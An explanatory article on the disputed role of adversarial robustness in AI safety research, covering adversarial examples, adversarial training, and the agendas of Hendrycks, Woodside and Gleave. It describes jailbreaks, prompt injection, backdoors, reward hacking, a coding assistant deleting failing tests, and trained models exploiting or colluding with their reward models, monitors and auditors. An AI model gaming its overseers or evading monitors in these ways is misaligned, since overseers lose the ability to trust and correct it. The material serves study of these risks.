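# The disputed place of adversarial robustness in machine learning safety research

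## What adversarial robustness is and how it entered safety research

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine learning system keeps behaving correctly when a person or an optimization process searches for inputs that make it fail. Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the system's outputs fit the examples. The resulting system can do very well on ordinary inputs and still fail badly on inputs chosen by an attacker. Computer scientists have studied this problem for more than twenty years, at first largely in spam filters. Since about 2016 it has also been part of AI safety research, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers consider it one of the field's main problems, while others regard it as a matter of misuse or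 product quality, with little bearing on whether AI systems pursue the right goals.

### Attacks and threat models

An adversarial example is an input chosen or altered so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. An image classifier then labelled the altered picture a gibbon with high confidence, though it looks the same as the original to a human.

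The change need not be small, though. Someone who wants to slip a virus past a malware detector can rewrite the program as much as he likes, provided it still does its damage. What counts as a fair attack therefore depends on the setting, and a claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what he may change and what resources he has. For a spam filter, the threat model might describe a spammer who cannot see the filter's code, may reword his message but must keep the link in it, and can send up to a thousand test messages. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model no experiment could properly refute a claimed defence. They also advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century.

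Research on images has mostly used one narrow threat model, in which the attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount, ε. Carlini and colleagues concede that this describes real attackers poorly. They defend using it because a model that fails against such a limited attacker will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, though success doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks.

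An adaptive attack is an attack designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker builds it after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence, and is limited only by the threat model. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives a simple case. Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how each small change to the input would alter the model's output. A defender can hide the gradient by having the model output only its top label ("airplane") and no probabilities. The attacker can still query the model, train a copy on its outputs, and find adversarial examples for the copy. These often fool the original as well, because the defence hid the gradient without correcting the model's errors.

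Researchers have been poor at attacking their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, even though the designers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. A published robustness figure is therefore best read as an upper bound, since a stronger attack may lower it.

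### Why tiny changes can add up

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker may shift each input by 0.05. If the attacker shifts inputs with positive weights up and inputs with negative weights down, each shift raises the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and all 1,000 together raise it by 5. If the classifier answers "gibbon" for any score above zero, a panda that scored −3 now scores 2 and is labeled a gibbon.

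In general, the score changes by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The change grows with n even though each input still shifts by only ε, so it can be large for images, which have many pixels.

Random shifts of the same size change the score far less, because they mostly cancel out. In the example above, moving each input up or down by 0.05 at random would typically change the score by about 0.16, roughly a thirtieth of the change an attacker can cause. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar contrast for handwritten digits. A network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it misclassified every adversarial version, even though those were much less distorted.

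Deliberately searching for a system's failures is useful even if no enemy will target it. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search has a better chance, and if a strong search finds none, that is decent evidence against accidental failures too.

The linear explanation holds exactly for linear models. It fits deep neural networks less well, because they stack many layers of weighted sums with nonlinear steps between them. If it applied to them as stated, a network would behave linearly all the way from an image to its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that the networks were more nonlinear along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic shows how small changes can be enough,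 but theorists are still studying why deep networks are so vulnerable. Recent work includes *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs found by attacking it. If stickers on a stop sign make a car's classifier read it as a yield sign, the developer adds stickered stop signs to the training data with the label "stop", trains again, attacks the new model, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its standard mathematical form:

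$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

It reads most easily from the inside out.

- $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label.
- $\delta$ is the change that the attacker adds to the input, and $S$ is the set of changes that the threat model permits, for instance all those that move no pixel by more than ε.
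- $f_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is its output on the altered input.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the correct label.
- $\max_{\delta\in S}$ is the attacker's move: of all permitted changes, take the one that makes the loss largest.
- $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over examples drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of data on which the model has to work.
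- $\min_\theta$ is the trainer's move: find the parameters that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible.

Ordinary training is the same formula with $\delta$ held at zero.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it. They take a small step that raises the loss, move the result back inside $S$ if it falls outside, and repeat this several times. The trainer then updates the parameters on the attacked input as if it were an ordinary one. If the loss were small for every $\delta$ in $S$, no permitted attack could succeed. This guarantee does not cover changes outside $S$, and it is weaker even inside $S$ because the maximum is only approximated.

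Adversarial training makes models more robust, but only partly. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a handwritten-digit model's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, using a quick one-step attack. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate near 90%. Mądry and colleagues used a stronger attack and reached 89% accuracy under attack on digits, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

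### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors

Attacks on language models use text, and many are jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb might explain it when the user asks for a scene in a novel.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is processing for someone else. For example, an assistant summarizing a user's email might follow an instruction in one message to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Researchers usually report an attack success rate for both kinds of attack, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, on which the attacker succeeds.

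An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, by tampering with the training data or the model itself, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. For example, a face recognition system might work correctly except that it admits anyone wearing a particular pair of yellow glasses. Carlini and colleagues put backdoors outside the scope of defences against adversarial examples, because those defences are designed for models that have not been tampered with.

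### Reward models and overseers

So far the searcher has been a person with a motive, but training can also do the searching. A reward model is trained to predict human judgements, and developers use its scores to train another model. For language models, people usually compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains the reward model on many such choices to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the common formulation, the predicted chance that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between the two scores. A second model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the second model towards answers that score higher. This method is attractive because human judgement is slow and expensive, and no person needs to look at most of the second model's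 answers.

The reward model is also the weak point. Reinforcement learning searches for outputs that the reward model scores highly, whether the scores are high because the answers are good or because the reward model is mistaken. If human raters tend to favour confident answers, the reward model may learn to give such answers higher scores, and the second model may learn to sound confident even when it has no good basis for its answer. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the overseer without doing what the score was meant to measure. An overseer is any person or model whose judgement is used to train or check another AI system. The process is similar in structure to the inner maximum in the formula above, but nobody involved intends harm.

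### Alignment, misuse and capability

Much of the disagreement is about whether to classify a given failure as a problem of alignment, misuse, or general capability. Alignment is getting an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. Misuse is people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. General capability is how well a system can perform a wide range of tasks, whatever it is trying to do. For example, if a coding assistant can fix a bug but instead deletes the failing test so that the work looks finished, that is an alignment failure. If it competently writes ransomware for a criminal, that is misuse. If it cannot find the bug, it lacks capability.

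Adversarial failures are hard to classify as either misalignment or lack of ability. A jailbroken model does what its user intends and what its developer forbade, so whether it is misaligned depends on whose intention counts. Researchers who mainly fear systems that pursue their own goals may see it as an obedient tool being misused. The panda image misclassified as a gibbon looks like a lack of ability, which would suggest that ordinary progress will fix the problem. But if robustness is mostly ability, research on it may speed up the development of the systems it was supposed to make safe. Such increases in general AI ability as a side effect of safety research are called capabilities externalities. An error in a reward model is also a lack of ability, but it can give the wrong goal to a system trained with that reward model.

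### From computer vision to safety agendas, 2013–2018

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in a paper about what neural networks learn, which barely discussed security. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a label they chose, and they found a barely visible one for every network and image they tried. In one set of altered pictures, the network labelled every picture "ostrich", though it had labelled the originals correctly. More surprisingly, many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on different data, so one unlucky training run could not explain the fault. Others had attacked classifiers before them, and Carlini and colleagues trace that literature back to 2004.

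Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier with excellent test results may not have learned the concept behind the labels, and that ordinary test data will not reveal this. Their argument later interested safety researchers.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out an agenda that many safety researchers took as a starting point. It covered accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. One of its five problems was robustness to distributional shift, in which inputs differ from the training data, though nobody has chosen them to differ. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that learned to clean on factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

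The agenda also discusses adversarial examples under reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues reason that a reward that refers to abstract concepts will probably need a learned model to recognize them, and that learned models have adversarial examples. They list adversarial training as one possible remedy but warn that it would address only part of the problem. Human attackers are not among the five problems and appear only in a list of related topics, under "security" (a criminal fools a face recognition system) and "abuse" (a criminal trains a system to break into websites). Both camps in the later dispute can find support in the agenda, since it treats exploitable reward functions as a main concern and attackers as a side topic.

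OpenAI went further in a February 2017 post co-written by Goodfellow, calling adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could work on at once. It argued that even simple algorithms already behave in ways their designers did not intend. That is true, but it is an argument from resemblance. OpenAI also mentioned the harder problem of agents far more intelligent than people, but gave no reason to think that a defence for image classifiers would work for such agents.

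*AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), distinguishes more sharply between robustness and specification problems. It presents a set of small grid-based games, each with a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance score that captures what the designers want. If the two are identical and the agent still does badly, the paper calls this a robustness problem; if they differ, it is a specification problem. Robustness to adversaries is one of the eight test problems, and reward gaming is classed as a specification problem. The distinction is clear when somebody writes the reward by hand, but less clear when the reward model is learned. If a learned reward model produces a faulty score, the agent trained on that score has a specification problem, and the reward model has a robustness problem.

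In September 2018 Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. As *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) summarizes the scheme, specification problems are gaps between the goal that designers intended and the behaviour that optimization brings out, robustness problems arise when some disturbance leads to unsafe behaviour, and assurance is about understanding a system and keeping control of it. The summary illustrates robustness with a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because it never met one in training. No attacker is involved. Robustness had become one of three headings at a leading laboratory, and the heading covered attacked inputs and merely unfamiliar ones alike. (A later roadmap, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), lists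 robustness and alignment as separate problems.)

### Where the views part

Definitions account for some of the disagreement. The rest turns on three factual questions.

If models become hard to fool simply by becoming more capable, dedicated research on robustness adds little. The early evidence was mixed. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could not withstand strong attacks and that larger ones did better. But Carlini and colleagues noted that attackers could reduce classifiers with superhuman accuracy to the level of guessing, and later attacks on superhuman Go programs showed more clearly that high capability does not guarantee robustness.

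If training, or the agents it produces, regularly exploits errors in reward models and other overseers, then making overseers robust is part of alignment, whatever it is called. If such exploits are rare, or easy for developers to spot and repair, the link between overseer robustness and alignment is much weaker.

Developers can try to contain misuse of a model that isn't robust by checking who gets access, monitoring how people use the system and closing accounts. How much a jailbreak matters depends on whether those measures still work when the model's own defenses fail.

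## The view that robustness is a pillar of machine learning safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 roadmap, is the clearest statement of the view that robustness is a necessary part of safety research. It was written by Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google, and John Schulman of OpenAI. They wanted research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, and they emphasized long-term risks and rare, extreme ones. They listed four problems that they thought researchers could start on immediately, beginning with robustness.

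They also argued for starting early. A report for the US Department of Defense had estimated that about 75% of the decisions that matter most for a system's safety come early in its development. Flaws in safety methods also take time to find. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the mistake. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks similarly exposed flaws in published robustness defences, though these flaws were found faster.

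### The four problems

| Problem | What researchers would work on | How it lowers risk |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Models that withstand attackers and rare, extreme events | Makes systems less vulnerable to hazards |
| Monitoring | Detecting anomalies and misuse, getting honest outputs, finding hidden functions such as backdoors | Reduces exposure to hazards |
| Alignment | Objectives that capture human values and hold up under optimization | Keeps systems from creating hazards |
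| External safety | Machine learning for cybersecurity and for better decisions by institutions | Reduces the hazards that systems meet in use |

The robustness part covers rare events as well as attacks. A self-driving car has to obey stop signs, but it should ignore one that a traffic officer holds upside down or one on somebody's shirt. Each case is rare, and even huge collections of driving data have not made cars reliable in all of them. Hendrycks and his co-authors also mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and erased a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. They think such systems need to do better than people, who handled the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 badly too.

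They wanted researchers to study attacks other than tiny changes to pixels. They accepted that simplified problems help a field make progress, but thought it unwise to concentrate on a single one. For instance, someone who wants to get an image past a copyright detector can rotate it. Defenders should therefore prepare for attacks that people can see and for attacks that nobody has described in advance.

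Real systems also have advantages that the standard image problem leaves out. A car has several cameras, so an image that fools one may conflict with what the others show. If a company keeps its model private, attackers can only send it queries, perhaps a limited number. Defences could also change while the system is in use, whereas most published ones stay fixed after training.

### Why robustness and alignment are separate

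The roadmap lists robustness and alignment separately because a system can fail at one while doing well at the other. A system with good objectives might still misjudge an unprecedented situation, or an attacker might turn it against its owner. Wrong objectives make a system dangerous even if no attacker can fool it.

Robustness and alignment still overlap. One of the alignment problems is proxy gaming, which means exploiting the flaws in a measurable stand-in for what people want. The roadmap's example is a story about a governor of Delhi who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to collect it. When one neural network supplies the objective and another maximizes it, part of the roadmap's proposed remedy is to make the first adversarially robust and regularly test it for loopholes. According to an appendix, proxy gaming and adversarial robustness address the same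 kinds of risk and the same kinds of hazard. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the four problems interdependent, so progress on one may depend on progress on another.

### The risk equation

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside returned to these problems in the fifth post of a series on "pragmatic AI safety", and used a formula to explain how the parts fit together:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

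Hazard is the amount of a source of harm, exposure is how much of it reaches the system, and vulnerability is how much damage it does once there. The 2021 roadmap illustrates these with a wet floor. A fan reduces the hazard by drying the floor. A warning sign reduces exposure because people walk around the puddle. Young adults are less vulnerable than the elderly because a fall does them less damage.

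Suppose an AI office assistant reads staff email and can make payments, and attackers send 10,000 messages a year with hidden instructions to pay them. A filter stops 90% of the messages, so exposure is 0.1. The assistant follows 5% of the hidden instructions it reads, so vulnerability is 0.05. The expected number of fraudulent payments is 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 50 a year. If adversarial training cuts vulnerability to 0.01, the number falls to 10. A filter that lets through only 2% of the messages would achieve the same reduction without changing the assistant. With both improvements, the number falls to 2, which is the argument for working on several layers of protection at once.

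Multiplying the factors works well for wet floors but can mislead when the hazard is a person. Attackers who find that only 1% of their instructions succeed may send five times as many messages, and with the original filter the company is back to 50 fraudulent payments. They may also keep rewording one message until it gets past both the filter and the assistant, then send it everywhere. In that case the factors are not independent, and measurements from last year's attacks will understate the risk.

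Hendrycks and Woodside use the formula to separate the research areas. Alignment reduces hazards that come from the model itself when it pursues the wrong goals, and robustness reduces vulnerability to hazards from any other source. The distinction is clear enough for the office assistant, where the attackers are outsiders, but it is odd for reward models. Defending a reward model against the model it trains counts as robustness, even though failure would produce a model with the wrong goals.

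### How important, how neglected, how tractable

The 2022 post rates each research area from one to three dots on three scales. It gives adversarial robustness three dots for importance, one for neglectedness and two for tractability. By the 2021 roadmap's definitions, three dots for importance mean that progress would directly reduce the more plausible risks of permanent catastrophe. One dot for neglectedness means that the topic is among the ten most researched at leading conferences, and two for tractability mean that researchers can expect to make steady progress.

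In 2021, the roadmap gave adversarial robustness only two dots for importance, one fewer than the 2022 post. The most likely explanation for the increase is that the argument about proxies had moved from alignment to robustness. The roadmap listed proxy gaming as a separate problem under alignment, with three dots. The 2022 post leaves it out of its four alignment directions and instead gives it as the first reason to work on adversarial robustness.

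That reason applies the worry about reward hacking to future AI systems, in which one model may score outcomes by how well they fit human values while another acts to raise the score. Hendrycks and Woodside expect the second model to do what the score was meant to reward if the first model's errors become hard enough to exploit. They write that a fully robust model of human values "should be safe to optimize". This is true only if "fully robust" includes being right about human values, because a scoring model could give answers that no search can shift and still be mistaken about what people value.

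The same reasoning applies to the people and automated systems that will monitor AI systems for destructive behaviour. A monitor is of little use if the system it watches, or a user, can find inputs that get past it. More generally, Hendrycks and Woodside hold that safe superintelligence requires very high reliability, and that a system cannot be that reliable without robustness to attack.

They also support work on adversarial robustness because they think it helps build a safety community within machine learning and improve the field's safety culture. The topic was already familiar to academic researchers, so it could bring in people who would not have started with power-seeking AI. This is a reason to support the research even if its technical results turn out to be of little use, but it is not evidence that those results will make advanced AI safer.

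Hendrycks and Woodside also defended the use of images against the complaint that safety researchers should not be working on photographs. Attackers can follow the gradient very effectively on images because pixel values vary smoothly, whereas attacks on text were much weaker in 2022. Hendrycks and Woodside expected attacks to grow stronger as models became more intelligent, so they thought images gave the best preview of defending against a powerful optimizer.

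The single dot for neglectedness reflects the size of the field. One paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on anomaly detection, another of their areas, had just over 1,000. But parts of the field had received little attention. Academics rarely had the computing power to study large models, and few people worked on attackers who had large budgets or used methods that defenders had not foreseen.

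Honest AI (models that state only what they hold to be true) and power-averseness (models that avoid gaining more power than they need) match robustness with three dots for importance and two for tractability, but they get a higher rating for neglectedness, at three dots. By this measure, one more researcher would usually do more good in those areas than in robustness, so someone who considers robustness indispensable could still advise a student to work on something else.

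### The criticisms they list

Hendrycks and Woodside end each entry with objections, which they do not necessarily share. The first objection to adversarial robustness is that most research studies particular small changes to images and ignores large distortions and unforeseen attacks. The roadmap had made nearly the same complaint, and it is hard to dispute. A related objection is that methods for images had so far carried over poorly to text. If that continued, it would weaken the argument that images are a good preview, at least for AI systems that work mainly with language.

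Another objection is that adversarial training for images sharply reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, which a developer under commercial pressure may not accept. Elsewhere in the same entry, this loss of accuracy looks like an advantage, because Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to avoid capabilities externalities, and a method that makes a model worse at its job is safe in that respect. (They made an exception for adversarial text written by people, which did seem to improve models in general.) Developers are more likely to use a method that reduces accuracy less, but one that improved the model outright would speed up AI development. The post reports that researchers were gradually reducing the loss of accuracy.

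The most radical objection is that two intelligent agents will necessarily collude as soon as they can reason about each other, whatever their goals. A robust scoring model would then offer no protection, because it would cooperate with the model it was supposed to judge. The post gives no evidence that collusion is inevitable, and the objection depends on that claim. If collusion is only possible, robustness still helps when the two models do not collude, and developers need something else for when they do. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest elsewhere in the post that honesty and transparency research would make collusion harder.

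### Two audiences

The roadmap and the post defend much the same list of problems to different readers. Hendrycks and Woodside explain that the roadmap was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. Its section on attacks therefore deals with intruders, malware and copyright filters. The roadmap also includes the argument about exploitable objectives, under alignment, but a reader could accept everything in the robustness section without considering human extinction. The post adds a few new areas and discusses how work on each problem might help to prevent an existential catastrophe.

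For Hendrycks, the purpose of the robustness pillar was to make very powerful AI systems safe, and its everyday uses gave other researchers a reason to work on robustness. His three co-authors on the roadmap did not write the post and may have had other purposes.

A drawback of this strategy was that a researcher could spend years on barely visible changes to photographs and count as working on one of the main problems of safety, even if the results had no bearing on reward models or monitors. The argument for three dots depends on robustness research that allows for unknown attacks and very determined attackers, and Hendrycks and Woodside themselves said few people were doing it.

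### Robustness in the agendas of 2025 and 2026

Robustness is still a heading in the broadest recent agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), but the topics under it have changed. The agenda grew out of a conference of researchers, companies and governments in April 2025. It borrows a sequence from safety engineering: specify how the system should behave, build it, then verify that it meets the specification.

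The building stage has a subsection on robustness. It covers harmful inputs such as jailbreaks, for which adversarial training is the main defence. It also covers tampering with the parameters of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and unwanted distillation, in which an outsider trains a copy of a model on its outputs. A few dozen steps of further training on harmful data could often undo the defences against tampering. The verification stage has a separate subsection on robustness testing, which includes failures that arise when several AI agents interact.

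The document defines robustness and alignment in similar terms. It notes that in much current research, alignment in practice means "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", and it describes robust systems as those that keep behaving as intended in a broad range of circumstances. On this reading, robustness is alignment under harder conditions, and it has a separate heading mostly for convenience.

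*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written for governments and published in February 2026, has no chapter or section named after robustness. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It covers defences against attacks on models under "technical safeguards and monitoring" and gives open-weight models their own section. The lack of a robustness section does not imply a demotion, because the survey sets no research agenda, and sorting risks by the kind of harm leaves no obvious place for a property that matters to several of them.

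The second Singapore agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), followed in July and has a subsection titled "Adversarial Robustness". More than 100 people contributed, including Hendrycks for the Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit he directs. The document aims to record points of broad agreement, so the subsection is good evidence that the participants accept robustness as a research priority, though we can infer little from it about how they would rank it.

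The subsection is mainly about deliberate attacks on models. It cites a competition that found over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use, and calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense". It also reports that developers have greatly increased the effort an attacker needs. The agenda places prompt injection research here too, while tampering with open-weight models now has its own subsection.

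Hendrycks and Woodside give two main technical reasons for the pillar, and the agenda puts both under other headings. Reward hacking is under specification. Monitors that must withstand evasion are under control, the agenda's term for watching over a system and intervening after it has been built. Someone who read only the subsection on adversarial robustness would think the topic was a branch of misuse prevention.

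## The view that alignment methods need robust reward models and overseers

Some safety researchers worry less about outside attackers than about training itself, which can exploit errors in the models that judge the system being trained. Adam Gleave made this case at length in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a research agenda from FAR.AI, the safety research nonprofit he co-founded in 2022 and leads as chief executive. Hendrycks and Woodside had given the same worry as one of several reasons to work on robustness. Gleave made it the main reason for concern but concluded that researchers should mostly look for ways to do without robustness.

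### Main systems and helpers

Gleave distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world (by talking to users, for instance), from helpers, which train or check the main system. Reward models are helpers, and so are tools that inspect the main system's internal workings.

Most proposals for aligning advanced AI rely on helpers, such as reward models and overseers. When a helper's score is the training signal, training can push the main system towards outputs that the helper wrongly scores highly. This reward hacking leaves the main system misaligned even without an outside attacker.

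This can happen even if the main system is neither clever nor hostile. The algorithms that find adversarial examples are often much simpler than the networks they fool. A more capable main system could also look for weaknesses itself. Its chances would depend on its computing power and on whether it had only rough information about the helper, could query it, or could read its parameters. Gleave doesn't think secrecy is enough protection, because human researchers have often fooled models they could not inspect.

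The argument depends on reward models and overseers being exploitable. Gleave's best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task. As evidence, he cited FAR.AI's attacks on superhuman Go programs and the slow progress in defending image classifiers. In 2022, a leading defence could guarantee correct labels for 77.8% of photographs in ImageNet, a large standard test set, if the attacker made only extremely faint changes. With somewhat larger changes, still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6%. The best undefended classifier labelled 91.0% of unaltered photographs correctly.

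Gleave concedes that most of this research concerns settings unlike alignment, and that helpers may have an easier task. He imagines a self-driving car whose reward model gives +1 for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing, but mistakenly gives +3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on the road signs. Someone could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time, but the car would still be penalized for crashing. A helper that judges catastrophes reliably may be good enough even if people can fool it about less serious outcomes.

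### How exposed each method is

Gleave rated five kinds of method on the main system's ability to exploit its helper, its incentive to do so, and the overall risk. He based the ratings on his own judgement rather than a formula.

Reinforcement learning from a reward model is rated medium for ability, high for incentive and high for risk. The incentive is high because the main system is trained directly to get a higher score from the reward model. People can correct the reward model during training, but the main system may find new errors in it faster than they can fix them, or it may learn to fool the people too.

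Scalable oversight gets the same ratings. It uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Help from AI should make people harder to trick, but it does not protect against an output that fools both the person and the models assisting them.

Imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy human demonstrations, has a low to medium risk of exploitation. The model has a medium ability to exploit flaws in its training signal but little incentive to do so, because training rewards it for matching the demonstrations and there is no score to inflate. The closest thing to reward hacking is copying accidental features of the demonstrations, which is fairly harmless. However, imitation only brings a model to about human-level performance.

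Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to get past that limit. A model trained by imitation answers hard questions by having copies of itself answer parts of them. A new model then learns to give the combined answers directly, and the process repeats. Gleave rates the model's incentive to exploit its copies' weaknesses as low, because it does better by avoiding questions that would make them fail. He rates its ability to do so as high, because a model is well placed to find its own weaknesses, and the overall risk as medium. One bad answer to a minor question could spoil every answer that depends on it.

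Auditing tools, which test the main system or inspect its internals, are rated low for ability, medium for incentive, and low to medium for risk. The main system may have little information about the tests, cannot train on them, and has only indirect influence over its own parameters. But a developer who has paid for an expensive model will probably respond to a failed test by adjusting the training and testing again rather than scrapping the model, which gives it another chance to pass. If a tool misses 5% of dangerous models, every retrained version is dangerous, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes within 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

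Training directly on an auditor's verdict is even riskier. Gleave cites a 2017 finding by Papernot and colleagues that adversarial training could produce networks that resisted the usual attacks but not adversarial examples made for another network. The training had made the networks better at passing the test but not much more robust.

### Three possible futures for robustness

How much this matters depends partly on when researchers solve robustness. Gleave counts it as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A system could meet this low standard even if swindlers always got 10% more out of it in a trade, or if attackers temporarily diverted most of its resources. He gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did), a 45% chance that they would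 solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would.

A sudden insight or gradual progress as models improve could solve the problem before transformative AI arrives. Even if a solution came late, people could still check much of the AI's work themselves in the meantime, though they might overlook rare or subtle exploits. Gleave also took seriously the possibility that adversarial examples show that current systems only imitate intelligence. In that case, transformative AI would be decades away, and truly intelligent systems might not have the problem.

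If the solution comes afterwards, it will probably be because much more money and effort went into finding it. A large part of the economy would depend on vulnerable systems, and AI could do some of the research. Gleave compares this with cryptography, where code-breakers kept up with code-makers for decades. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but experts still think its successor, adopted in 2001, is secure in practice. The problem is the period before the solution arrives. A developer can protect an unfinished system from outsiders by keeping it off the internet, but cannot keep it away from its helpers, because they need access to its behavior to train it.

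If nobody ever solves robustness, attack and defence will keep improving together. Gleave points out that intelligence hasn't made people robust, since cults still persuade members to give up their money and sometimes their lives. A hostile state or a misaligned AI could then trick even a well-aligned main system. AI systems might deter one another from attacking, agree not to attack, or come under the protection of a single dominant system. Gleave considers deterrence unstable, partly because it is hard to tell who carried out a cyberattack.

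The last two probabilities add up to an 80% chance that developers will have to align transformative AI using helper systems that can be exploited. These probabilities are guesses, but they explain why FAR.AI did not make its agenda depend on solving robustness.

### Alignment that tolerates exploitable helpers

Gleave agrees with Hendrycks and Woodside that robustness is a crowded field, and he rates the prospects for progress as only low to medium. He was more excited about what *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls fault-tolerant alignment, methods that work even when the helpers are exploitable. The computer security equivalent is restricting what a program may do, so that a flaw causes little damage, rather than fixing the program's flaws. Fault-tolerant alignment still needs some component that developers can trust, but a small component is easier to secure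 than the whole system.

One such measure is to isolate auditing tools so that the main system cannot query them and their results do not feed into its training. Another is to use several independent helpers and treat an alarm from any of them as a warning. Because adversarial examples often transfer between models, the helpers should work in very different ways.

Developers can isolate a reward model only to a limited extent, because its scores have to reach the main system. They can instead limit how hard training pushes on it. The usual way is to penalize the main system for drifting away from a base model, typically one that has learned by imitation:

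$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the main system, $y$ is an answer it gives, $r(y)$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_0$ is the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the main system's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

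Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the base model gives a certain worthless answer one time in a million. If the reward model scores all other answers equally but mistakenly scores this one 5 points higher, the trained model will give it about one time in 7,000. If the mistake is 20 points, the trained model will give it more than 99% of the time. The penalty therefore limits the effect of moderate errors but not of very large ones.

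Sampling several answers from the base model and keeping the one with the highest score gives firmer protection. The worthless answer can be selected only if the base model produces it, so with 100 draws the chance is at most one in 10,000, however much the reward model overrates it. Gleave cites a 2022 finding by Gao and colleagues that this method works about as well as reinforcement learning while staying closer to the base model. But generating many answers for each one used takes a lot of computation, so he suggests training a model to produce the selected answers directly.

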